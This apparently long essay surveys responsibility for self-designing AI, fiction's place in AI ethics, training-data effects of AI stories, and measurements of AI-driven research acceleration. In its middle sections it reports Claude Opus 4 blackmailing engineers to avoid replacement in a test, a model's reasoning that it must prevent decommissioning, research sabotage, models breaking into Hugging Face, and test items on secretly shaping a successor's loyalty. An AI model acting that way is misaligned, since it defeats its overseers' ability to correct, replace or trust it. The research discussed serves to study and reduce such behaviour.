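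Matthias would see a wider gap here than in the lift, because A puts another layer of machine-made code between people and the product. He is right that nobody could have predicted the rule. But he also holds that society can't realistically do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle the tasks. That may be true of a tower with sixteen lifts, but it is less obviously true of a clinic where nurses could answer the telephone before B arrived.

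On Floridi and Sanders's view, A and B are probably both moral agents, and the clinic can switch B off that afternoon without waiting for anyone to apportion blame. The company can also correct A so that A doesn't build the same fault into the next program. These are sensible first steps, but they don't pay for the man's care. Under their theory he can also turn to the company, because organisations can be moral agents too. For Moor, B is at most an implicit ethical agent, with whatever caution A built into it. A might produce a fluent account of why B demoted short calls, which investigators would find useful, but the people who put B between the man and a nurse still owe him an explanation.

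Behdadi and Munthe, philosophers at the University of Gothenburg, would drop the question of whether A and B are moral agents. They find that participants in that debate use so many different concepts of agency that they are often not disagreeing about the same thing. They would instead ask how far artificial systems should take part in practices where people normally hold one another responsible. For the clinic, that means asking whether B should order the queue at all, who must explain its mistakes, and who pays. Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, agrees that AI's place in society is for people to decide, since they make both the machines and the ethical systems.

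Behdadi and Munthe discuss a proposal that a person agree in advance to take responsibility for what a machine does. They object that if the machine really were a moral agent that deserved blame, no volunteer could take the blame away from it, any more than a mother can become guilty of her adult son's burglary. The objection holds for guilt but not for the duties to explain and compensate, which people take on for others all the time and which a state can impose on a company that never volunteers. Some of these duties can be assigned without any new theory. Müller suspects that people who work on ethics and policy underestimate how much existing rules, such as product liability, already cover.

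Their practical approach has its own difficulty, which they call the demarcation problem. There may be no test that admits every human being who belongs in the practice of holding one another responsible and also keeps all machines out. The clinic can manage without a solution because people can hold the company responsible. The problem would matter more if they ever wanted to hold A responsible instead.

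Self-design may even make it easier to assign responsibility in some cases. After a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths, investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence, and could not easily blame any one person. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands. When A does the work of forty programmers, the managers who gave it the job share the blame with fewer people.

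Suppose a company releases an AI system, A, which designs B, which designs its own successor, and so on, without anyone asking for these systems. The company would still be a cause of every later system, but after a thousand rounds that would mean very little. It matters more whether somebody could have stopped each round and had a reason to. As long as people can inspect the next system or refuse to run it, they can be held responsible for letting it go ahead. If copies are running on computers that nobody can reach, the last such decision was the release of A. People can still be blamed for that, but blaming them no longer enables anyone to repair the damage. Bostrom worries about this situation, and "follow the humans" is little help once it has arrived.

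A company that lost track of a series of self-designing machines might say that nobody could have expected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment and was surprised by how fast it spread. Worms were new, so it was hard to say whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept surprise as an excuse today. The company would have a weaker excuse than he had, because novelists and mathematicians have been describing its kind of accident since 1932.

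## The case for fiction and imagined futures in ethics

Defenders of science fiction think it can give ethics early warning of what machines might do. They also argue that stories make values vivid and let people with no technical training join a technical debate. None of this requires a story to be a good forecast, so Yudkowsky's objection to treating films as evidence doesn't rebut these arguments.

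### What a long story adds to a short one

Philosophers of AI already use fiction. Bostrom's paperclip machine, Omohundro's chess robot and Matthias's galloping toy dog all appear in stories a few sentences long. Such thought experiments leave out everything except the feature the philosopher wants to test. A novel includes what they omit, such as people who want different things from the machine and have to make decisions before they are ready.

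*Science Fiction as Resource for the Moral Imagination* (2023) defends the longer form. It starts from the philosopher Amy Kind's claim that no unbridgeable gap separates one person's experience from another's. Stories let readers test a moral rule from a point of view they don't share, and science fiction suits this because it is distant from the present but still connected to it. The essay's example is C. Robert Cargill's novel *Day Zero*, in which a robot nanny must decide whether to protect the boy in its care during a machine uprising. Following that decision may help a reader understand loyalty better, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build a loyal robot.

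*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the novelist Chen Qiufan, who says speculative stories can "serve as a warning" and "spark empathy and deep thinking". The article concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine public confidence in useful applications of AI.

Some evidence from older technologies suggests that frightening stories can help. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a Royal Society report, came out of four workshops that the society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and a Cambridge research centre held with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. In the report, some participants say that fear of nuclear disaster encouraged the people working on nuclear power to build safety into their culture. A hopeful story did the industry more lasting harm. In 1954 the head of the American atomic agency promised electricity "too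 cheap to meter", and people still cited the promise decades later as an example of hype. These are the recollections of people who took part in the debates, so they show how a story might help or harm, but not how often stories do either.

The argument about outsiders is easier to support. According to the report, few people know much about how AI works, but participants in public dialogues ask what an application is for, who benefits from it and why anyone needs it. People can ask these questions without understanding neural networks, and a story can give them a situation to ask about. Stories can also raise these questions with engineers. An article in Communications of the ACM praises a computing ethics course that Burton and colleagues built around science fiction texts.

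### Coeckelbergh's reservations

*Science Fiction as Resource for the Moral Imagination* also draws on the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, who only partly supports the case for fiction. According to its publisher, his book *AI ethics* (Coeckelbergh, 2020) moves away from "science fiction fantasies" towards concrete problems such as bias and transparency. In the Social Trends Institute interview *AI Ethics for Real Scenarios Leave Sci Fi for the Movies*, he calls science fiction "a great starting point" for philosophers, but complains that far-future scenarios often dominate the ethical discussion and distract from surveillance, privacy and accountability. He recommends keeping a distance from "Frankenstein-like narratives".

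Coeckelbergh reached this view by reading *Frankenstein* closely. In passages quoted in *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics*, he points out that Mary Shelley's novel used the science of its day, including electricity and anatomy. He thinks Frankenstein-like stories about AI stress a gap between creator and creation and give little hope of closing it. Readers who notice that assumption can ask whether it holds for real AI systems, which companies keep correcting, retraining and selling long after release.

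*Frankenstein* is a counterexample to the complaint that stories about artificial beings hide the people responsible for them. Victor Frankenstein makes the creature, abandons it and spends most of the book facing the results. The scholar Ed Finn, quoted in *Communications of the ACM*, thinks a better conversation about the novel would be about "the deep connection between scientific creativity and our responsibility to ourselves and one another". Fiction doesn't have to leave out the makers, though *The Terminator* largely does.

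Hermann (2021) raises a more general difficulty in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. She argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience, and that writers often make AI human-like or autonomous to serve the drama. Some of the reasons, according to the Royal Society's report, are that films need bodies on the screen, conflict holds an audience's attention, and a perfect world makes a dull plot. These pressures distort the portrayal of AI in a known direction, so a careful reader can allow for them. It is harder to allow for what writers leave out. For example, a program that quietly gives some loan applicants a lower score has no face or motive, and problems like bias are, according to the report, difficult to turn into compelling stories.

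### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on the Royal Society project, looked for patterns in this material. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works and sorts its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
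| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control connects the two columns. People who expect to be in charge of a machine that does all the work like the prospect, while those who expect to lose their wages don't. A separate analysis using a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first Royal Society workshop, also found that control, or its loss, is a recurring motif in films about AI.

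The singularity narrative has no row of its own because the scheme sorts stories by what people want or fear from machines, not by how the machines came to exist. Kurzweil's version fits best under immortality. *Colossus* belongs under uprising, and Campbell's story of idle humans in 2538 belongs under both ease and obsolescence. Self-improvement seems to be a plot device that can serve almost any of these hopes and fears, which may partly explain why people who accept the same plot interpret it so differently.

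Cave and Dihal chose both fiction and non-fiction, and the works they cite range from an ancient Greek epic to a consultancy's report on AI in healthcare. That range suits a study of what people have imagined, but the 300 works can't show how common each hope or fear is, let alone how many readers share it, because nobody has a complete list of such works from which to draw a random sample. Cave and Dihal also argue that these perceptions, even when they have little to do with the real technology, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI. This is plausible, but showing it would require evidence about engineers and legislators. The Royal Society's report recommends gathering some through a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers' choice of career and research.

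### A narrow range of authors

If people rehearse moral choices through stories, it matters who writes them. The Royal Society's report describes a "narrative injustice" in which some groups rarely write the best-known stories about AI, rarely appear as protagonists, and often appear as stereotypes. In *Ex Machina*, for example, a man has to judge whether a female robot has human-like intelligence, and he is chosen because he will be attracted to her. Stock pictures of robots tend to show white plastic figures with Caucasian features.

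The report attributes this partly to money. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes because, as the director Lana Wachowski put it, "Originality cannot be economically modelled." The *Terminator* films have therefore shaped the British and American idea of AI since 1984, and British newspapers use the same image when they cover AI safety. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a statement about the report, contrasts these films with Japanese fiction, where an intelligent machine is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon.

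The report also suggests that the fear of domination by AI might reflect the history of colonialism and patriarchy, whose defenders claimed that their own group was intellectually superior. This would help to explain why so many writers on superintelligence assume that a more intelligent being will rule less intelligent ones, as Vinge did when he compared people to rabbits. It is only a suggestion, however, and the assumption could be correct about machines even if it has an ugly history.

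The scholarship has a similar limitation. The report covers the English-speaking West, and according to Reviews in History, so does *AI Narratives*, the collection that Cave and Dihal later edited with Sarah Dillon. A single example, a robot cat, is weak evidence for conclusions about Japan. Critics have shown that the canon is narrow, but they have not yet shown how differently people would think about superintelligence if they had grown up with other stories.

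### Whether films change opinions

Most of these arguments, both for and against fiction, assume that stories affect what people think. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this assumption for people's views on autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to frighten the public.

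Young and Carpenter published their experiment in a political science journal in 2018 and describe it in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and television programmes they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half afterwards. If reminding people of *The Terminator* made them more hostile to the weapons, the first half should have been more hostile than the second. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

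Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that using the campaign's alarming name in the question did not change support for a ban. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if they had answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that most people fear these weapons because of the weapons themselves.

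The result for heavy viewers is hard to interpret because they chose to watch the films themselves. People who dislike military machines may enjoy films that cast them as villains. Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, so the effect of the reminder on these viewers is better evidence, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

The lack of an overall effect is also weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment compared people who had just thought about the films with people who had not, but nearly everyone in both groups had grown up in a country where such films are common. If years of exposure had already shaped everyone's opinions, thinking about the films again would make little difference. A better test would assign people to different stories and compare their opinions afterwards.

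*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. If stories about AI have similar effects, surveys that ask whether people fear AI may be measuring the wrong thing. A story could change what readers think is justified to stop a dangerous machine, even if it doesn't change their forecasts about AI.

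Newer surveys by Brewer and colleagues (2022) and Nader and colleagues (2022) link science fiction viewing to attitudes towards AI, but they also leave it unclear which came first.

### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI may now influence AI systems as well as human readers. Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers adjust the model using sample conversations and judgements about which answers are better. If a model fresh from pretraining receives the prompt "You are an AI assistant", it has to predict what such an assistant would do, based on what people have written about AI. If people have mostly described machines that deceive their makers, the model may predict deception and so deceive. Researchers call this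 self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which makes them very small beside the leading commercial models. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The main comparison had four conditions:

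- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same kind of text without most discussion of AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000.
- **Misaligned documents added:** ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems make bad choices.
- **Aligned documents added:** ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems face similar choices and make good ones.

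Other language models wrote the added documents, including research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of questions, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses between giving its successor the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the questions based on articles, but not those in a second set based on textbooks.

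The table shows how often the models chose the unacceptable answer. It also includes two versions that received the added documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. The final column shows results for a prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
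| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is poor evidence that a model has become hostile, since both figures are close to the 50% that guessing would produce. The 74% is much more convincing, and so is the improvement from good examples, which carried over to the textbook questions.

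The third row is a reason for caution about removing dark stories from the internet. After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout behaved better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They can't fully explain the pattern, and they had the resources for only one training run per condition. The models also only had to choose between two written answers, which is a much simpler task than running a company's computers.

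The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, either. The filter removed news and technical writing about AI along with the science fiction, so the fall from 45% to 31% might be due as much to the loss of safety research as to the loss of fiction. Bostrom's warning that a machine would resist shutdown, for example, describes the same behavior as a story about a machine that does.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

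In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional test scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced by another system. A year later, in a post on X quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Some headlines narrowed this explanation to fiction alone, including Leistner's (2026) *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

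The company's technical account puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the model might have picked it up from other training, or gaps in safety training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with software tools. In their view, the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They say it "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect an AI to behave that way.

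In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. Researchers also trained models on new stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. Misbehaviour fell even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

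This is good evidence that stories can change a model's conduct, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original problem, because good examples might help wherever the bad ones came from. Anthropic did not test whether a Claude trained without science fiction would still make threats. Blackmail is also an old plot in novels, and a model could have learned it from a thriller that isn't science fiction.

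The findings also complicate Bostrom's argument. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model's reasoning is that decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its goal, so it must prevent the decommissioning. This is almost exactly Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence. The model may have worked out the argument itself, which would support him, or it may have repeated one found in thousands of its training documents, perhaps including his. The transcript would look the same in either case, and the engineer would receive the same threat.

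Critics who call the narrative mere talk usually mean that it affects the world only by capturing people's attention. These experiments suggest that it can also have effects through training data, even if nobody believes it. A company can collect text containing the narrative, train a model on it and give the model access to email without any employee expecting a singularity. This makes the narrative harder to dismiss, but not more accurate. A model that makes threats because machines in stories do so has not designed a better machine, and its behaviour is little evidence of whether a better machine would escape control.

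### Better stories as a remedy

The results above give writers who worry about AI little reason to keep quiet, since adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues think this may be because their good documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, while a model trained on filtered text has hardly seen such choices. If they are right, a story that is useful for training a model has some of what Chen wants in stories for people, because it must show the danger before anyone can reject it.

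Cheerful stories about AI had little effect on their own. Tice and colleagues also tried more than 5,000 rewritten works of public-domain fiction, about 880 million tokens in total, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. These did far worse than the documents about specific dilemmas. Much of the text in stories is scenery and plot, and few of these stories involved high-stakes decisions. The dilemma documents also had an advantage because they resembled the test questions.

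Kutasov and colleagues had more success with about 12,000 stories, totaling only about 30 million tokens. Adding these stories to other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the AI's reasons and inner life as well as its actions, and the models were much more capable, so the two results don't directly conflict. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't know which feature of the stories matters, and that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

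Explanations seem to matter more than fiction does. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples that just showed an AI refusing to misbehave, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, with no story, lowered it to about 1%. These results give some support to the philosophical case for fiction, which values stories for the deliberation they show rather than for their happy endings.

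For human readers, the Royal Society's report recommends a wider range of authors, more stories about everyday uses of AI and more public discussion, but says that trying to control public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable". A company that trains a model, however, routinely controls what the model reads, and Tice and colleagues warn that the same methods could give a model the values of bad actors. The report's complaint about narrow authorship applies more strongly here than it did to Hollywood, because a language model wrote Anthropic's morally improving stories, following a constitution that Anthropic wrote.

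## How far machines now design their successors

Anthropic trains newer language models on stories written by older ones, so AI systems already help to build their successors. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and AI companies do not agree on one. According to the Associated Press's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some use the term for any feedback from AI that improves a model, while others mean AI that improves models fully autonomously. AI feedback has been improving models for years, but no AI yet does this fully autonomously.

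### Any help, or no people

Anthropic uses the strict definition, under which the term means AI that can develop the next generation of AI entirely by itself, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Epoch AI, a nonprofit organisation that tracks the technology, has a scale for the cases in between. It rates each task separately, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where nobody needs to step in. The levels between cover assistance and collaboration, and at AL4 AI does most of the task from a general instruction while people only supervise. The same company could be at AL5 for fixing bugs and AL0 for deciding what to build.

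These definitions concern how much of the work people do, not how fast it goes. A machine could take ten years to design its successor without help. A team of people could also keep getting faster, as long as each version of their software helped them build the next. An intelligence explosion requires acceleration, whoever does the work, so evidence that AI does more of the work is not yet evidence of an explosion.

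### Who does what in making a model

People still set the goal for a new model, such as better performance on long programming tasks, and decide how much computing power to use on it. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own laboratory, reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produce. Researchers also move computing power between projects. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, extra work on other models made up for about 85% of the following week's drop.

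AI has a larger role in choosing training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose data and training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best proposals reduced them significantly. But people had chosen which failures to target, and public benchmarks already measured them, so the agents had a clear goal.

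AI has gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. A typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024. People still review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck, much as Thorstad would have predicted. The amount of code also doesn't measure its quality. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, lists a March 2026 study in its *Notes* in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

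AI also runs many of the experiments. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of speeding up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But everyday research is messier than this exercise, which has a fixed goal and an obvious measure of success. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

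AI also analyses the results, but people decide which ones to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The pause matters for responsibility because it shows that people could still interrupt the making of a successor.

### A quarter of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it can do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The share was 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but no part that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

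To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each kind was. IT之家 describes the procedure without criticising it, but some doubt is reasonable because Anthropic used its own product to grade that product's importance. An outside team could check a sample of the grades by hand.

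A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes the more basic objection that measuring the fraction of work AI does ignores how AI changes which work a company does. If researchers used to run ten careful experiments a month, and now run the same ten while agents run ninety low-effort ones, AI's share has risen from zero to 90% even though the researchers' own work hasn't changed.

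OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, published by eWeek, explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total counts hours spent on bad ideas the same as hours spent on good ones. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

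John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He said attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor gains but not big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to those leaps. In his view, Anthropic's charts show research moving towards full autonomy and speeding up as AI takes over, because AI works so much faster than people. He called building such a system "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

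Thickstun and Aguirre disagree less than it seems, because Thickstun is describing what people have done with AI and Aguirre is warning about what happens if people are no longer needed. Thickstun's account makes the word "recursive" less alarming, but a rise from 1% to 26% in about five months is hard to describe as a continuation of earlier practice. Aguirre's extrapolation also has a gap, because the 26% consists of tasks that somebody gave to Claude and supervised. A company could raise that share to 100% without any AI system choosing what to work on.

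### Longer tasks and faster progress

The best-known measure of what AI can do without help is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours.

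The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the tasks involve software, and the longest ones have answers that a program can check.

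Faster AI progress also doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when Claude was writing very little of anyone's training code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering and with greater use of reinforcement learning, both of which people developed.

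METR tried to separate the causes of faster AI progress at one company, Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the causes simply add up, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

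METR calls these estimates highly uncertain. One index gives 1.9 times the old rate, but other ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still thinks the central finding is significant, because METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

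That extrapolation assumes the doubling will repeat. Faster researchers do not produce equally faster progress, because experiments still need chips and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double, and Anthropic thought the requirement was much higher. If Redwood's guess is right, an eightfold increase in code is less dramatic than it sounds. People are also poor judges of their own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies that found people overestimated the benefit.

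### Judging what is worth doing

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and methods are worth the effort. AI systems seem much weaker at this than at programming, which is a reason to doubt that they will run a laboratory soon.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a Claude model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, then asked AI models to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and human researchers an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did little better than random guessing, although both were among the best models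 on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance. But the human standard is also uncertain. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they talked, and the 77% applies to cases that remained after a discussion and two rounds of filtering. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may all be wrong about which project would succeed.

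*IdeaTaste* (2026) judged AI research proposals against published research. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The models identified the problems that people went on to study, but rarely the approaches they took. Experts who compared proposals and papers without knowing which was which gave the lowest marks to the proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were not simply better ideas that nobody had tried.

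METR had a similar result when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees found none of these tests useful. The weakness also extends beyond research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November trial of six leading models on tasks from the organisation's own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

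There is stronger evidence that AI systems lack research judgement now than that they will continue to lack it. Anthropic has some evidence that their judgement is improving. It showed models records of research sessions, each cut off just before the researcher took a wrong turn. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Selecting sessions in which the researcher went wrong favours the models, but it doesn't explain the improvement if both models faced the same sessions.

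### What would settle the question

The first stage of Campbell's *The Last Evolution* has partly come true. In the story, machines do the laboratory work and the discovery starts from a human hunch. This roughly describes Anthropic in 2026, where AI writes most of the code for its successors, runs many of the experiments and has probably made the whole effort faster. That is enough to refute the claim that self-improvement is a fantasy. But no known AI system has produced a better machine on its own initiative, as F-2 does next in the story, and nobody has shown that gains from one generation repeatedly make the next arrive sooner. Altman's claim that the singularity is here requires at least that repeated acceleration.

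A company could test whether AI improvement feeds on itself by keeping its number of researchers and computing power fixed through several generations of models, giving the researchers each new model as soon as it was ready, and recording how long each further gain took. If the intervals kept shrinking, the answer would be yes. If they shrank once and then stayed the same, AI would be speeding up research, but the gains would not be compounding. If they grew again, Thorstad would be right that ideas are getting harder to find faster than machines can compensate. The record would have to include work without checkable answers, because otherwise the company might discover only that its models were getting better at tests.

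No competing company will hold its staff and chips constant to answer a philosophical question. Outsiders could make a rougher estimate by adjusting for changes in both, if companies published their staffing, chip counts and rates of progress. Outsiders could also run a smaller trial in which teams of equal size and budget work on the same open-ended research problem, each using a different generation of model.

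Full autonomy is harder to test safely. Testers would have to let an AI system choose the goals, spend the computing budget and approve the result, then check whether its successor was better. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full autonomy safely, and Aguirre would say that it is a mistake to run the experiment at all.

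## Whether talk of superintelligence displaces present harms

People who call superintelligence a distraction are making a causal claim. One could test it by checking whether rising attention to superintelligence reduces the attention, policy or money devoted to present harms. These might not have fallen at all, and if they did, something else might have been the cause.

Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours on AI one year, all of them on discrimination. The next year it spends 15 hours on discrimination and 10 on superintelligence. Discrimination's share has fallen from 100% to 60%, although the committee spends five more hours on it, so critics and defenders can each cite a correct figure. Whether superintelligence displaced discrimination depends on what the committee would have done otherwise. If it would have spent all 25 hours on discrimination, the subject lost 10 hours.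 If talk of extinction got the members more interested in AI, and they would otherwise have spent 10 hours on discrimination again, the subject may have gained 5. Researchers can't observe what the committee would have done had it never heard of superintelligence, so they have to find or build something to compare it with.

Displacement could also happen among one group but not another. Newspaper readers might worry about biased software as much as ever while ministers stop discussing it, or the other way round.

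### What headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

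Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read a set of five headlines with their opening lines. One set described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another described its immediate harms, and the third described its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

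Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. They realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

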